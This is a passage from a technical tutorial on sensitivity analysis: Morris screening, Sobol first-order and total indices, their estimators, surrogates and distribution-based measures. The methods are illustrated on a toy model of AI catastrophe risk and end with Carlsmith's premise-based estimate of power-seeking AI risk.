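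### Deciding that an input is negligible

There is no natural cutoff for μ*. Rutjens and colleagues describe one rule that divides each input's μ* by the total for all inputs, then drops inputs from the smallest upward while their combined share stays below a chosen percentage. In the sixteen-run model, lag has 15.6 percent of the total and form has 15.8 percent. A 5 percent limit would keep every input, while a 25 percent limit would drop lag and keep form. When a limit separates two inputs with such similar shares, that is a reason to keep both.

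Wrongly dropping an input is usually worse than keeping a useless one, because later stages of the analysis won't vary the dropped input. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive version of Morris screening that takes extra samples for inputs that look unimportant, which makes wrongly dropping one less likely.

The best check is to test the dropped inputs together. Campolongo and colleagues screened a chemical model of dimethyl sulfide, a gas from ocean plankton that may affect the climate. The model had 56 uncertain inputs, and each run took one to five minutes. After 570 runs, they identified the 14 least influential inputs across five outputs. A separate variance calculation showed that these 14 together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance of every output. An analyst can do a similar check on a catastrophe model with less computation by varying only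 the dropped inputs, at several settings of the others, and seeing whether the probability of catastrophe changes.

### Sharp triggers

Morris screening handles thresholds poorly. Suppose a single visible AI accident occurs in year two, and society responds only if the accident is at least as severe as a trigger level. With a one-year lag and a strong, immediate response, the probability of catastrophe is 16.6 percent if society responds and 63.2 percent if it doesn't, a jump of about 47 points. In this example, the trigger is on a scale from 0 to 1, with four levels and a step of 2/3.

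If the accident's severity is 0.02, only the lowest trigger level sets off a response. Half of the possible moves cross the threshold, and each gives an elementary effect of 47 ÷ 2/3, or 70 points, so μ* is 35. A severity of 0.32 gives the same μ* because it lies between the same two levels. But the trigger causes eleven times as much variance at 0.32 as at 0.02, if it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. At a severity of 0.35, every move crosses the threshold and μ* doubles to 70 points, although the output can never change by that much.

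A coarse grid can also miss an important effect. The trigger's μ* would be zero if the response worked only for triggers between 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because the public dismissed earlier ones as false alarms and later ones came too late. None of the four levels falls in that range.

Small steps have the opposite weakness. With a step of 0.05, only about one move in twenty crosses a given threshold, so ten paths would miss it more than half the time. A move that does cross it produces an effect of more than 900 points. It is safer to place levels on both sides of any known threshold, repeat the screening on a shifted grid, and look at the individual effects as well as their averages.

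Failed runs need similar care. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a simulator of human physiology, used 20 paths through seven inputs and calculated effects only from pairs of runs where neither was flagged as faulty. This keeps bad numbers out of the averages, but if a catastrophe model tends to crash just beyond a threshold, the same rule would discard the moves that cross it.

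### Why μ* is not a share of the uncertainty

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes Morris results as only semi-quantitative. They are good evidence for dropping an input and reasonable evidence for a rough ranking, but they don't show what fraction of the spread an input causes. In one of Campolongo and colleagues' tests, with nine inputs in three groups, the most important group's μ* was about 7.5 times the next group's, but its share of the variance, counting interactions, was about 100 times as large. In another test, μ* reversed the order of two groups with similar variance shares.

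This is partly because variance depends on squared effects, which gives large effects extra weight. In the sixteen-run model, the μ* of strength is 2.2 times that of lag, but its average squared effect is about five times as large. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, derive the exact relationship between Morris measures and variance shares that include interactions.

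## Sobol indices: dividing the variance among the inputs

Sobol indices measure the share of a model's output variance that each input causes, both alone and in combination with others. In the sixteen-run model, learning the strength of the response would reduce the variance by 34 percent on average, while learning the lag would reduce it by 7 percent.

### Splitting the output into effects

Call the output Y and the inputs X₁ to Xₖ, and suppose that the inputs are independent. The starting point is the average output over all input values, f₀. The main effect of an input is the distance between f₀ and the average output when that input has a particular value:

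fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ] − f₀

Here E[Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ] is the average of Y over all the other inputs, with Xᵢ held at xᵢ.

In the sixteen-run model, f₀ is 49.43 percent. The eight runs with a strong response average 41.47 percent and the eight with a weak one average 57.38 percent, so the main effect of strength is −7.95 points for a strong response and +7.95 for a weak one. The main effect of the trigger is nearly as large, at −7.88 points for the 4 percent trigger and +7.88 for the 12 percent trigger.

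If these two effects simply added up, the runs with a strong response and a 4 percent trigger would average 49.43 − 7.95 − 7.88 = 33.60 percent. The four runs actually average 28.85 percent. The remaining −4.75 points are the interaction effect of strength and trigger at those values. In general, the interaction effect of two inputs is whatever the mean and the two main effects leave unexplained:

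fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Xⱼ = xⱼ] − f₀ − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)

Effects of three or more inputs follow the same pattern: take the average output with those inputs held fixed, then subtract f₀ and every smaller effect among them. Once all the inputs are included, the effects add up exactly to the model's output:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + … + f₁₂…ₖ

The variance splits in the same way because every effect averages to zero over each of its own inputs. Take any two different effects. At least one input belongs to one of them and not to the other, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. So when we square Y − f₀ and average the result, all the cross products vanish and only the squares remain:

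Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Each V is the variance of the effect with the same label. This step needs independent inputs. If early triggers tended to occur with strong responses, for example, the cross products would not vanish and the total variance would not simply be the sum of the V terms.

### The first-order index and the total index

The first-order index of an input is the variance of its main effect as a share of the output variance:

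Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ, Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y), is the share of the variance in the output Y that an analyst should expect to eliminate by learning Xᵢ. This is because Var(Y) equals Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) plus E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)], and the second term is the variance expected to remain once Xᵢ is known.

The total index reverses the exercise. Suppose that every input except Xᵢ is known. Any variance that remains must involve Xᵢ, either alone or through an interaction:

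Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total index of input i is the sum of all the variance parts whose label includes i, divided by the output variance. It is therefore at least as large as the input's first-order index, and the difference is the share of variance from interactions that involve the input. The first-order indices of all inputs add up to at most 1, while the total indices add up to at least 1 because they count each interaction once for every input in it. Both sums equal 1 only if there are no interactions.

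With the total index, analysts don't have to compute every part of the variance separately. A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 parts, which is 15 for four inputs and about 8.6 billion for 33. Computing a first-order and a total index for each of the 33 inputs gives only 66 numbers.

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol′ published the indices in Russian in 1990, and an English translation appeared in 1993. Homma and Saltelli proposed the total index for single inputs in 1996. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), Sobol′ called the definition of the indices more or less evident. He considered the breakthrough to be a way to estimate them from the model's outputs alone, without knowing its equations.

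### The indices of the sixteen-run model

Each input has two equally likely values, so each effect is the same size in every run, positive in half of the runs and negative in the other half. Its variance is that size squared. The main effect of strength contributes 7.95², or 63.3 squared percentage points, out of a total variance of 185.4 (0.01854 if probabilities run from 0 to 1). The first-order index of strength is 63.3 / 185.4 = 0.34.

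The total index of strength uses the variance that remains once the trigger, lag and form are known. Only two results are then possible, one for the strong setting and one for the weak. Two equally likely results d points apart have a variance of d²/4. With the 4 percent trigger, one-year lag and immediate form, the results are 16.6 and 51.7 percent, and the variance is 308. With the 12 percent trigger, three-year lag and gradual form, they are 62.4 and 62.9 percent, and the variance is less than 0.1. The average variance over all eight cases is 96.0, and dividing it by the total variance of 185.4 gives a total index of 0.52.

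| Input | Average risk at each value | Variance of main effect | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 41.5% strong, 57.4% weak | 63.3 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Trigger | 41.5% low, 57.3% high | 62.0 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Form | 45.8% immediate, 53.1% gradual | 13.3 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Lag | 45.8% one year, 53.0% three years | 13.0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 151.6 | 0.82 | 1.19 |

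(The sums come from unrounded figures.)

Main effects account for 82 percent of the variance and interactions, mostly between strength and trigger, for the other 18 percent. Strength and trigger are almost tied on the first-order index, as they were on μ*. Strength has a clearer lead on the total index because squaring gives extra weight to its largest effect, 35 points.

A first-order index of 0.34 means that learning the strength of the response would remove 34 percent of the variance on average, which would shrink the standard deviation by only 19 percent, from 13.6 points to about 11. That average covers two very different cases. If the response turned out to be weak, the variance would fall from 185 to 14, because a weak response leaves the risk above 50 percent whatever the other inputs are. If it turned out to be strong, the news would be good but a forecaster would be less certain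 of the risk than before, because timing and form would then matter more and the variance would rise to 230.

Milton and Brown (2025), in *Sobol' Matrices for Multi-Output Models with Quantified Uncertainty*, show that the index also equals R² from regression. Here, R² is the squared correlation between the full model's output and the best prediction that uses only the chosen input. Predicting 41.5 percent for every strong response and 57.4 percent for every weak one would therefore give an R² of 0.34.

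### Which inputs to measure and which to fix

The first-order index helps decide which input to study first, a use specialists call factor prioritization. If a research project could settle only one of the four inputs, and all four cost the same to settle, strength would be the best choice by a small margin.

The total index helps decide which inputs can stay fixed at one value, a use known as factor fixing. A low first-order index is not enough to justify fixing an input, because an input with almost no effect of its own can still have a large effect through interactions. In *sensobol*, a guide to their software package, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) model a population that grows toward a limit, with an uncertain growth rate, limit and starting size. The growth rate has a first-order index of only 0.03 but a total index of 0.76, so fixing it because of its low first-order index would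 remove most of the variance in the output.

Learning the growth rate alone would remove only 3 percent of the variance on average, even though its total index is 0.76. Most of its influence comes from an interaction with the starting size, so the two are worth measuring together.

Sobol′ also proved how the error from fixing an input relates to that input's total index. The error is the average squared difference between the original output and the output with the input fixed, divided by the output variance. It is never smaller than the total index, whichever value the analyst picks. If the analyst picks the value at random from the input's distribution, the error averages twice the total index and has at least a 50% chance of being below three times the total index.

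In the sixteen-run model, fixing the lag at either of its values gives an error of exactly twice the lag's total index, or 0.20. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 6.2 percentage points, too large to ignore. Fixing the lag at one year would also lower the average risk from 49.4 to 45.8 percent. For an input with a total index of 0.01, the typical error would be about 2 percentage points.

### Estimating the indices from samples

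Most models have too many combinations of input values to list in a table, and continuous inputs have infinitely many. The analyst therefore has to estimate the indices from a sample of runs.

Estimating a first-order index directly from its definition wastes runs and overstates the index. For the lag, this method means choosing many values of the lag, running the model several times at each one with random values of the other inputs, averaging the results at each value, and calculating the variance of the averages. This variance, the index's numerator, is too high because an average of a few runs also varies by chance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that the excess is (Var(Y) − Vᵢ)/n on average, where n is the number of runs per value. With ten runs per value in the sixteen-run model, the lag's index would average 0.16 instead of 0.07.

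A better approach compares pairs of runs. If two runs share the value of one input and have independent values of all the others, any tendency for their results to rise and fall together must come from the shared input. The covariance of the two results is exactly Vᵢ. The standard procedure gets such pairs from two tables of input values:

1. Draw two independent tables, A and B. Each has N rows and k columns, and each row is a complete set of input values.
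2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call this table Cᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed tables.

Rows with the same number in B and Cᵢ share only input i, while the corresponding rows in A and Cᵢ share everything except input i. The first pairing gives the first-order index through a formula that Saltelli and colleagues published in 2010, and the second gives the total index through a formula that Jansen published in 1999:

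Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(B) × [f(Cᵢ) − f(A)] / Var(Y)

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) × Σ [f(A) − f(Cᵢ)]² / Var(Y)

Both sums run over the N rows, f is the model's result for a row, and Var(Y) is the variance of the results from A and B.

In Saltelli's formula, the average product of f(B) and f(Cᵢ) is Vᵢ plus the squared mean, because the two rows share input i. The average product of f(B) and f(A) is only the squared mean, because those rows share no inputs, so subtracting it leaves Vᵢ. Jansen's formula uses the fact that the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance. Half the average squared difference is therefore the variance that input i causes when the other inputs are fixed.

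Suppose a row of A contains the safest combination in the sixteen-run model, at 16.6 percent, and the same row of B contains the most dangerous, at 62.9 percent. Replacing only the strength value in A's row with the one from B raises the result to 51.7 percent, an increase of 35.1 points. For the total index, this row contributes half of 35.1², or 616, to an average that should approach 96. For the first-order index, it contributes 62.9 × 35.1, or about 2,210, to an average that should approach 63.

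Contributions this large relative to the target make the first-order estimate noisy. Sobol′ recommended subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from every result before calculating. This doesn't change the true indices, but in the example it shrinks the contribution from 2,210 to 475. With 1,000 random rows, it would reduce the standard error of the lag's first-order index from about 0.054 to 0.014. The index itself is only 0.07, so the estimate could be almost useless without the subtraction.

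The lag's total index would have a standard error of about 0.006 from the same rows. Jansen's formula needs no adjustment because the mean cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Sobol′ proved that squared differences estimate the total index at least as precisely as products do, and that products are at least as precise for the first-order index. The standard procedure therefore uses both kinds of formula.

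Even with the mean subtracted, small first-order indices are hard to estimate because the calculation still takes a small difference between two noisy averages. Zhang and Chen describe a formula by Art Owen that uses four sets of input values instead of two and works well for indices below about 0.1.

### How many runs it takes

Tables A and B and the k mixed tables take N runs each, so the total is N(k + 2). For 33 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 35,000 runs. On a single processor, the whole analysis takes under ten hours if each run takes a second, or 24 days if each run takes a minute.

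SALib's *Concise API Reference*, the manual for a widely used Python package, explains that the package also calculates interactions between pairs of inputs by default, which an analyst may not want. This raises the number of model runs to N(2k + 2), or 68,000 in the same example.

No single value of N suits every model. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, suggests at least 4,096 rows (20,480 runs) for a model with three inputs and more for complex models, but its own example uses only 1,024 rows.

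Ranking inputs correctly can take far fewer runs than estimating their indices accurately. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly generated models with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula was among the best, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between its rankings and the true ones. Its rankings became almost perfect at 40 to 60 runs per input, or about 1,300 to 2,000 runs for a model with 33 inputs. Four of the other formulas reached median correlations of only 0.2 to 0.35 and sometimes reversed the ranking.

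The test favors this result because its "true" indices also came from Jansen's formula, though with a much larger sample, and because its random models concentrated about 80 percent of the effects in 20 percent of the inputs, which makes ranking easier. Ranking is harder in the sixteen-run model because its two leading inputs, strength and the trigger, are close together. With 50 random rows, the standard error of strength's total index would be about 0.13, while its lead over the trigger is only 0.05. On the first-order index, the lead is less than 0.01 and even 1,000 rows would leave a standard error of 0.03, so it would be more honest to report a tie.

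### Choosing the sample points

Random points cluster and leave gaps. Quasi-random points follow a fixed sequence that fills the input space more evenly, so the averages usually settle with fewer points. The most common choice in sensitivity analysis is the Sobol sequence, which Sobol′ also invented. Each point has 2k coordinates between 0 and 1, half of which go to a row of A and half to the same row of B. The analyst then converts each coordinate to a value of its input. For the form of the response, for example, a coordinate below 0.5 could mean an immediate response and any other coordinate a gradual one.

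In the comparison by Puy and colleagues, seven of the eight formulas estimated the indices more accurately with quasi-random points than with random ones. The guide to *sensobol* cites evidence that random points can do better when interactions among many inputs are important, but it recommends quasi-random points for a model whose behavior is unknown.

The Sobol sequence is balanced in blocks whose size is a power of two, so a sample should have 1,024 rows rather than 1,000. In a GitHub discussion (2021), a SALib developer quotes Owen's warning that 1,000 points may well be less accurate than 512. Analysts used to skip the first few points because they contain repeated values. SALib now advises against this because careless skipping can reduce accuracy. Instead, it scrambles the sequence, a randomization that removes the repeats.

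### Checking whether the estimates have settled

A bootstrap gives a margin of error without new model runs. The analyst draws N rows at random from the original N, with repeats allowed, keeping each row's results from A, B and every mixed table together, and recalculates all the indices. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, the analyst takes the middle 95 percent of each index's recalculated values as its interval. The method treats rows as independent, which quasi-random rows are not, so the intervals are only a guide.

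Puy and colleagues bootstrapped a standard eight-input test function after 10,240 runs. These are the results for three of its inputs:

| Input | First-order index (95% interval) | Total index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 (0.584 to 0.854) | 0.799 (0.728 to 0.868) |
| 2 | 0.184 (0.110 to 0.261) | 0.243 (0.217 to 0.269) |
| 3 | 0.025 (−0.005 to 0.054) | 0.035 (0.030 to 0.039) |

The first-order intervals are much wider than the total ones. The two intervals for input 1 overlap, so the estimates alone don't prove that it interacts with another input, although the function's equation shows that it does.

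A true index can't be negative, but an estimate from Saltelli's formula can. According to SciPy, negative values are numerical errors that more rows should reduce. A value such as −0.005 with an interval that includes zero is harmless and means the index is too small to measure with that sample. A value of −0.2 would suggest that none of the estimates are ready to use. Jansen's formula for the total index adds up squares, so it can't produce a negative value that would reveal such errors.

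A dummy input is an extra input that the model ignores. Its true indices are zero, so its estimates show how much error the method produces. In the test function, Puy and colleagues could distinguish only inputs 1 and 2 from the dummy. The total index of input 3 fell below the dummy's upper limit, even though input 3's interval was narrow and well above zero.

The estimates should also satisfy the constraints on the true indices, such as that an input's total index can't be lower than its first-order index. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that the usual formulas can violate this constraint. A small violation is ordinary noise, but a large one means more rows are needed. The most direct check is to double N and see whether the indices, and any decision based on them, stay the same.

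If they don't, the extra runs need not be divided equally among the inputs. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that concentrating runs on the most important inputs improved the estimates, and that designs with two basic tables, like A and B, outperformed designs with more.

### Using runs that already exist

A modeler who has already run the model thousands of times with random inputs, as Epoch AI did with its 10,000 runs of the takeoff model, can estimate first-order indices from those runs. The modeler sorts the runs by one input, divides them into bins, averages the output in each bin, and compares the variance of these averages with the variance of all the results. The same runs can then be sorted by each of the other inputs in turn. They can't give Jansen's total index, because no two of them differ in only one input.

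With 10,000 runs in 50 equal bins, each average comes from 200 runs, so chance adds at most about 0.005 to an index. The same sample can be used for every input, whether there are 3 or 33. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) notes that similar methods exist for total indices but have been impractical because they need far more samples. An existing sample can therefore show which inputs are most worth measuring, but it is poor evidence about which ones can be fixed at a single value.

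If the first-order indices from such a sample add up to nearly 1, interactions contribute little of the variance, and the total indices can't be much higher than the first-order ones. If they add up to 0.5, interactions account for half of the variance, and new runs are worthwhile.

### Replacing a slow model with a surrogate

When 35,000 runs would take too long, an analyst can fit a surrogate, a fast approximation of the model, to a few hundred runs and calculate the indices from the surrogate. Common surrogates include sums of polynomials and Gaussian processes, which predict the output at untried points with a margin of error. For some surrogates, a formula gives the indices without further sampling. Milton and Brown say that accurate direct estimates take 10,000 runs or more and that some form of surrogate is indispensable when data are limited. They also derive standard errors for indices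 calculated from a Gaussian process.

Using a surrogate adds error to the Sobol indices. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) separates this error from the sampling error that arises if the analyst estimates the surrogate's indices from random points. Running the surrogate a million times reduces only the sampling error, so a narrow bootstrap interval from those runs would show that the surrogate's indices are estimated precisely, but they could still differ from the original model's.

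A surrogate can hide interactions completely. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, use a surrogate that adds up separate curves, one for each input. It performed about as well as a polynomial surrogate at estimating the relative sizes of the first-order indices of a 15-input test function. But it cannot represent interactions, so its first-order indices always add up to 1.

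Such a surrogate, fitted to the sixteen-run model, would explain 82 percent of the variance, which looks like a decent fit. It would give strength an index of 0.42, trigger 0.41, and form and lag 0.09 each. The ranking would be right, but the missing 18 percent comes from interactions, which the surrogate's indices would not show. An analyst should therefore test a surrogate on runs that were not used to fit it, especially runs near a trigger, to find where it fails.

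Most surrogates assume a smooth output, so triggers are difficult for them. In Panin's analysis, errors shrink fastest for smooth models with few inputs. For two of the three polynomial families, the bound on the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2p/d), where n is the number of runs, p measures smoothness and d is the number of inputs. With p = 2 and 33 inputs, ten times as many runs would lower the bound by only about a quarter. Real errors can shrink much faster, particularly if only a few inputs matter, so it often helps to screen the inputs first and build a surrogate for those that remain.

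### Models that give a different answer each time

The models discussed so far always give the same output for the same inputs. Some catastrophe models instead simulate individual histories with random events, so two runs with identical inputs can end differently. The analyst then has to decide whether to include that randomness in the variance.

Suppose the output of each run in the sixteen-run model were only whether a catastrophe happened. With an average risk of 49.4 percent, the variance of this yes-or-no result would be 0.25. The inputs would account for 0.0185 of that, or 7.4 percent, and chance for the rest. The first-order index of strength would drop from 0.34 to 0.025. This index would measure how much knowing the strength helps predict whether a catastrophe happens, but the probability is the right output for explaining why estimates of the risk disagree.

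To get a probability from such a model, the analyst runs it many times at each setting and averages the results. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), a study of infection risk, applies Jansen's formulas to outputs estimated this way. The averages need to be precise because Jansen's formula counts any difference between two rows as an effect of the input that changed, even if the difference is due to chance. With 100 simulated histories per setting and new random events each time, the lag's total index would come out at about 0.20 instead of 0.10, and an input with no effect would get 0.11. With 10,000 histories per setting, the index for the input with no effect would fall to about 0.001.

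Averaging over the noise can also hide an input that matters. Hart and colleagues give the example of an output μ + σW, where μ and σ are uncertain inputs and W is random noise with a mean of zero. Averaging over the noise first leaves only μ, so σ gets an index of zero however uncertain it is. Hart and colleagues instead calculate the indices for each value of the noise and study how the indices vary. With this method, if μ ranges from 0 to 1 and σ from 1 to 2, the first-order index of σ averages 0.34.

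This problem can arise for outputs such as the number of deaths or the year of the catastrophe, but not for a yes-or-no outcome, whose probability fully determines its distribution. If the analyst averaged first, an input that made the year much harder to predict without changing its average would appear to have no influence.

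## How the chosen output and input ranges change the ranking

In the sixteen-run model, strength is slightly more influential than the trigger when the output is the probability of catastrophe. An analyst can change this ranking without altering the model's equations, either by expressing the output differently or by changing which values each input can take.

### Asking whether the risk exceeds a threshold

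If someone only needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above 50 percent, each run counts as 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Eleven of the sixteen runs count as 1, so the variance is 11/16 × 5/16 = 0.2148.

All eight runs with a weak response are above 50 percent, but only three of the eight with a strong response are. These shares, 1 and 0.375, each differ from the overall mean by 0.3125, so the main effect of strength has a variance of 0.3125² = 0.0977 and a first-order index of 0.45. Changing only the strength moves the risk across 50 percent in five of the eight combinations of the other parameters. The variance due to strength is 1/4 in those five and zero in the other three. Its average is 0.156, which gives a total index of 0.73.

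| Input | Probability: first-order | Probability: total | Above 50%?: first-order | Above 50%?: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Trigger | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Form | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Lag | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The strength and trigger of the response are no longer nearly tied. The trigger, lag and form matter only if the response is strong, which is why the share of variance from interactions rises from 18 to 35 percent.

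Changing the threshold to 60 percent changes which input ranks first. Only four runs exceed it, and all four have the 12 percent trigger. The trigger's first-order index is then 0.33, and the other three inputs have 0.08 each. A yes-or-no output also ignores how far a result is from the threshold, so it treats results of 16.6 and 42.5 percent as the same. An analyst who uses a threshold should have a reason for its exact value and should check whether a small change to it alters the ranking.

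### Probability, log and log-odds scales

Sobol indices stay the same if the analyst multiplies the output by a constant or adds a constant to it. The ranking is therefore the same whether the output is a percentage or a fraction, and whether it is the probability of catastrophe or of survival. According to *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015), these are the only changes of scale that leave the indices unaffected in general.

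On the probability scale, a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. On a log scale, the rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 30 to 60 percent, because both are doublings. Log-odds, ln[P / (1 − P)], stretch both ends of the probability scale equally, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 98 to 99 percent.

The first-order indices of the sixteen-run model vary with the scale:

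| Output | Strength | Trigger | Form | Lag | Share from interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 18% |
| Log-odds of catastrophe | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 20% |
| Log of the probability of catastrophe | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 27% |
| Log of the probability of survival | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 14% |
| Rank of the run, from 1 to 16 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 6% |

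The cumulative hazard is minus the log of the probability of survival, and the trigger explains the most spread in both. Strength ranks first for the log of the probability of catastrophe, because that scale stretches the differences among the safest runs, all of which have a strong response. The gaps between the two parameters are small here, but two analysts who both report using "the log scale" could rank different parameters first.

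Replacing results with their ranks makes the largest difference. Eleven of the sixteen results lie between 51 and 63 percent, so the few points that a higher trigger adds under a weak response move a run past several others. At the safe end, a gap of 11 points between two neighboring runs counts as only one rank.

*Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of how nanoparticles form, found that taking logs of the outputs reduced interactions so much that the total indices almost equaled the first-order ones. For one output, however, the intervals on the log scale became too wide to support a firm conclusion. According to the study, results for a transformed output also don't always apply to the original.

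An analyst may also choose the log scale because a surrogate fits the output better there. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) fits surrogates to a groundwater model on both the original and log scales. The surrogate's error in the standard deviation was 4.7 percent on the original scale and 2.6 percent on the log scale. A better fit is a good reason to build the surrogate on the log scale, but the sensitivity indices then describe the spread in the logarithm of the output. To get indices for the original output, the analyst can convert the surrogate's predictions back before calculating them.

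### Measures that do not use variance

Some measures give the same result on every scale in the table because they compare whole distributions. Pianosi and Wagener introduced one of these, PAWN, in *A simple and efficient method for global sensitivity analysis* (2015). It compares the share of all runs at or below each output level with the share among runs where one input is fixed at one value. The largest gap between the two shares measures that value's influence, and the analyst then takes the mean, median or maximum of these gaps across the input's values.

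In the sixteen-run model, half of all runs are at or below 55 percent. The share is seven eighths among runs with the low trigger and one eighth among those with the high trigger. Both shares differ from the overall share by 0.375, so the trigger's PAWN index is 0.375. The largest difference is 0.31 for strength and 0.19 for form and lag. PAWN therefore places the trigger clearly first, as ranking the results did, because neither measure depends on how far apart the results are.

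Emanuele Borgonovo proposed another such measure, delta, in 2007. It is half the average area between the output's probability density curves before and after the analyst learns an input's value. Delta can't rank the inputs using the sixteen results as they stand, because all sixteen differ. Learning any input rules out exactly half of them, so every input gets a delta of 0.5. Grouping the results into bands solves this, but the ranking then depends on the width of the bands. Bands of 10 percentage points put strength (0.31) above trigger (0.25), but with bands of 20 points, strength drops below trigger, to 0.19, while trigger stays at 0.25.

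Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, varied PAWN's settings, including the number of runs, the number of intervals for each input, the random sampling and the summary statistic. They used four test functions whose skewed outputs should have favored PAWN. One function had six inputs that acted only through interactions. The range of PAWN values for these inputs overlapped by 75 to 95 percent with the range for inputs that had no effect, and by 35 to 90 percent even with close to ideal settings. For total Sobol indices, the overlap between inputs with and without an effect was at most 4 percent.

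Puy and colleagues do not recommend abandoning PAWN and see a role for such measures when the output has a long tail. The page for the SAFE Toolbox, a software package that includes PAWN, gives similar advice for highly skewed or multi-peaked outputs. It adds that an analyst can limit PAWN to part of the output range, such as the extreme values. Sensitivity measures are also hard to estimate when outputs span orders of magnitude. *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2020) presents estimators based on cumulative distributions for such cases.

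*An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) scores an input by how the runs fill a grid, and uses ranks so that the shape of the output's distribution doesn't distort the result. But the nanoparticle study notes that ranks can understate inputs that act mostly through interactions. In the sixteen-run model, using ranks reduces the interaction share from 18 to 6 percent.

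An analyst concerned with a bad but plausible case can use a quantile as the output, such as the level of risk that only 5 percent of runs exceed. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) studies sensitivity indices for quantiles. Reversing the sign of the output turns the index for the 95th percentile into the index for the 5th, so analyzing unusually high risk is the same as analyzing unusually low chances of survival.

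### Multiplying independent premises

Many estimates of AI risk have a simpler structure than the sixteen-run model. They multiply the probabilities of several premises that must all be true for a catastrophe to happen, with each probability conditional on the earlier premises. If the analyst treats these probabilities as uncertain and independent, a short formula gives all the Sobol indices.

Let Y = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₖ. The coefficient of variation of an input, cᵢ, is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Dividing each input by its mean gives a factor with an average of 1, a variance of cᵢ² and an average square of 1 + cᵢ². The factors are independent, so the average square of their product is the product of their average squares. The variance of Y, divided by its squared mean, is therefore

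D = (1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²) … (1 + cₖ²) − 1

If only Xᵢ is known, all the other factors average to 1, and the expected output rises and falls in proportion to Xᵢ. The relative variance of the main effect is then cᵢ². Multiplying out D gives one term for each combination of inputs, and the terms that contain cᵢ² add up to cᵢ² times the product of (1 + cⱼ²) for all the other inputs. The indices are therefore

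Sᵢ = cᵢ² / D

Tᵢ = cᵢ² × Π (1 + cⱼ²) / D, with the product over every j other than i

*Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013) gives the same variance parts and concludes that a premise's importance depends on its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A premise with a mean probability of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points is therefore as important as one with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 30 points.

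Suppose there are six premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 30 or 90 percent. Each probability has a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a coefficient of variation of 0.5. D is 1.25⁶ − 1 = 2.81, so each premise has a first-order index of 0.25 / 2.81 = 0.089 and a total index of 0.27. The first-order indices add up to 0.53, so interactions account for the other 47 percent of the variance.

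This interaction disappears on a log scale because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. Each premise's first-order and total indices are then both 1/6. An interaction in this kind of model therefore doesn't show that one premise affects another in the real world.

The same formula gives the indices for the 50 percent threshold. The risk stays below 50 percent only if the response is strong and works early enough. The response is strong with a probability of 1/2, and a strong response works early enough in five of the eight combinations of trigger, lag and form. A condition that holds with probability q has a squared coefficient of variation of (1 − q)/q, which is 1 for the strong response and 0.6 for the timing. D is therefore 2 × 1.6 − 1 = 2.2, so strength has a first-order index of 1/2.2 = 0.45 and a total index of 1.6/2.2 = 0.73, as before. When an outcome requires several conditions,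 the least likely one has the largest index.

### Uncertainty about a probability

The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The first of its six premises is that it will be feasible to build AI systems that can plan strategically. Later premises are that aligning these systems will be difficult, that they will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying Carlsmith's original probabilities for the premises gives about a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

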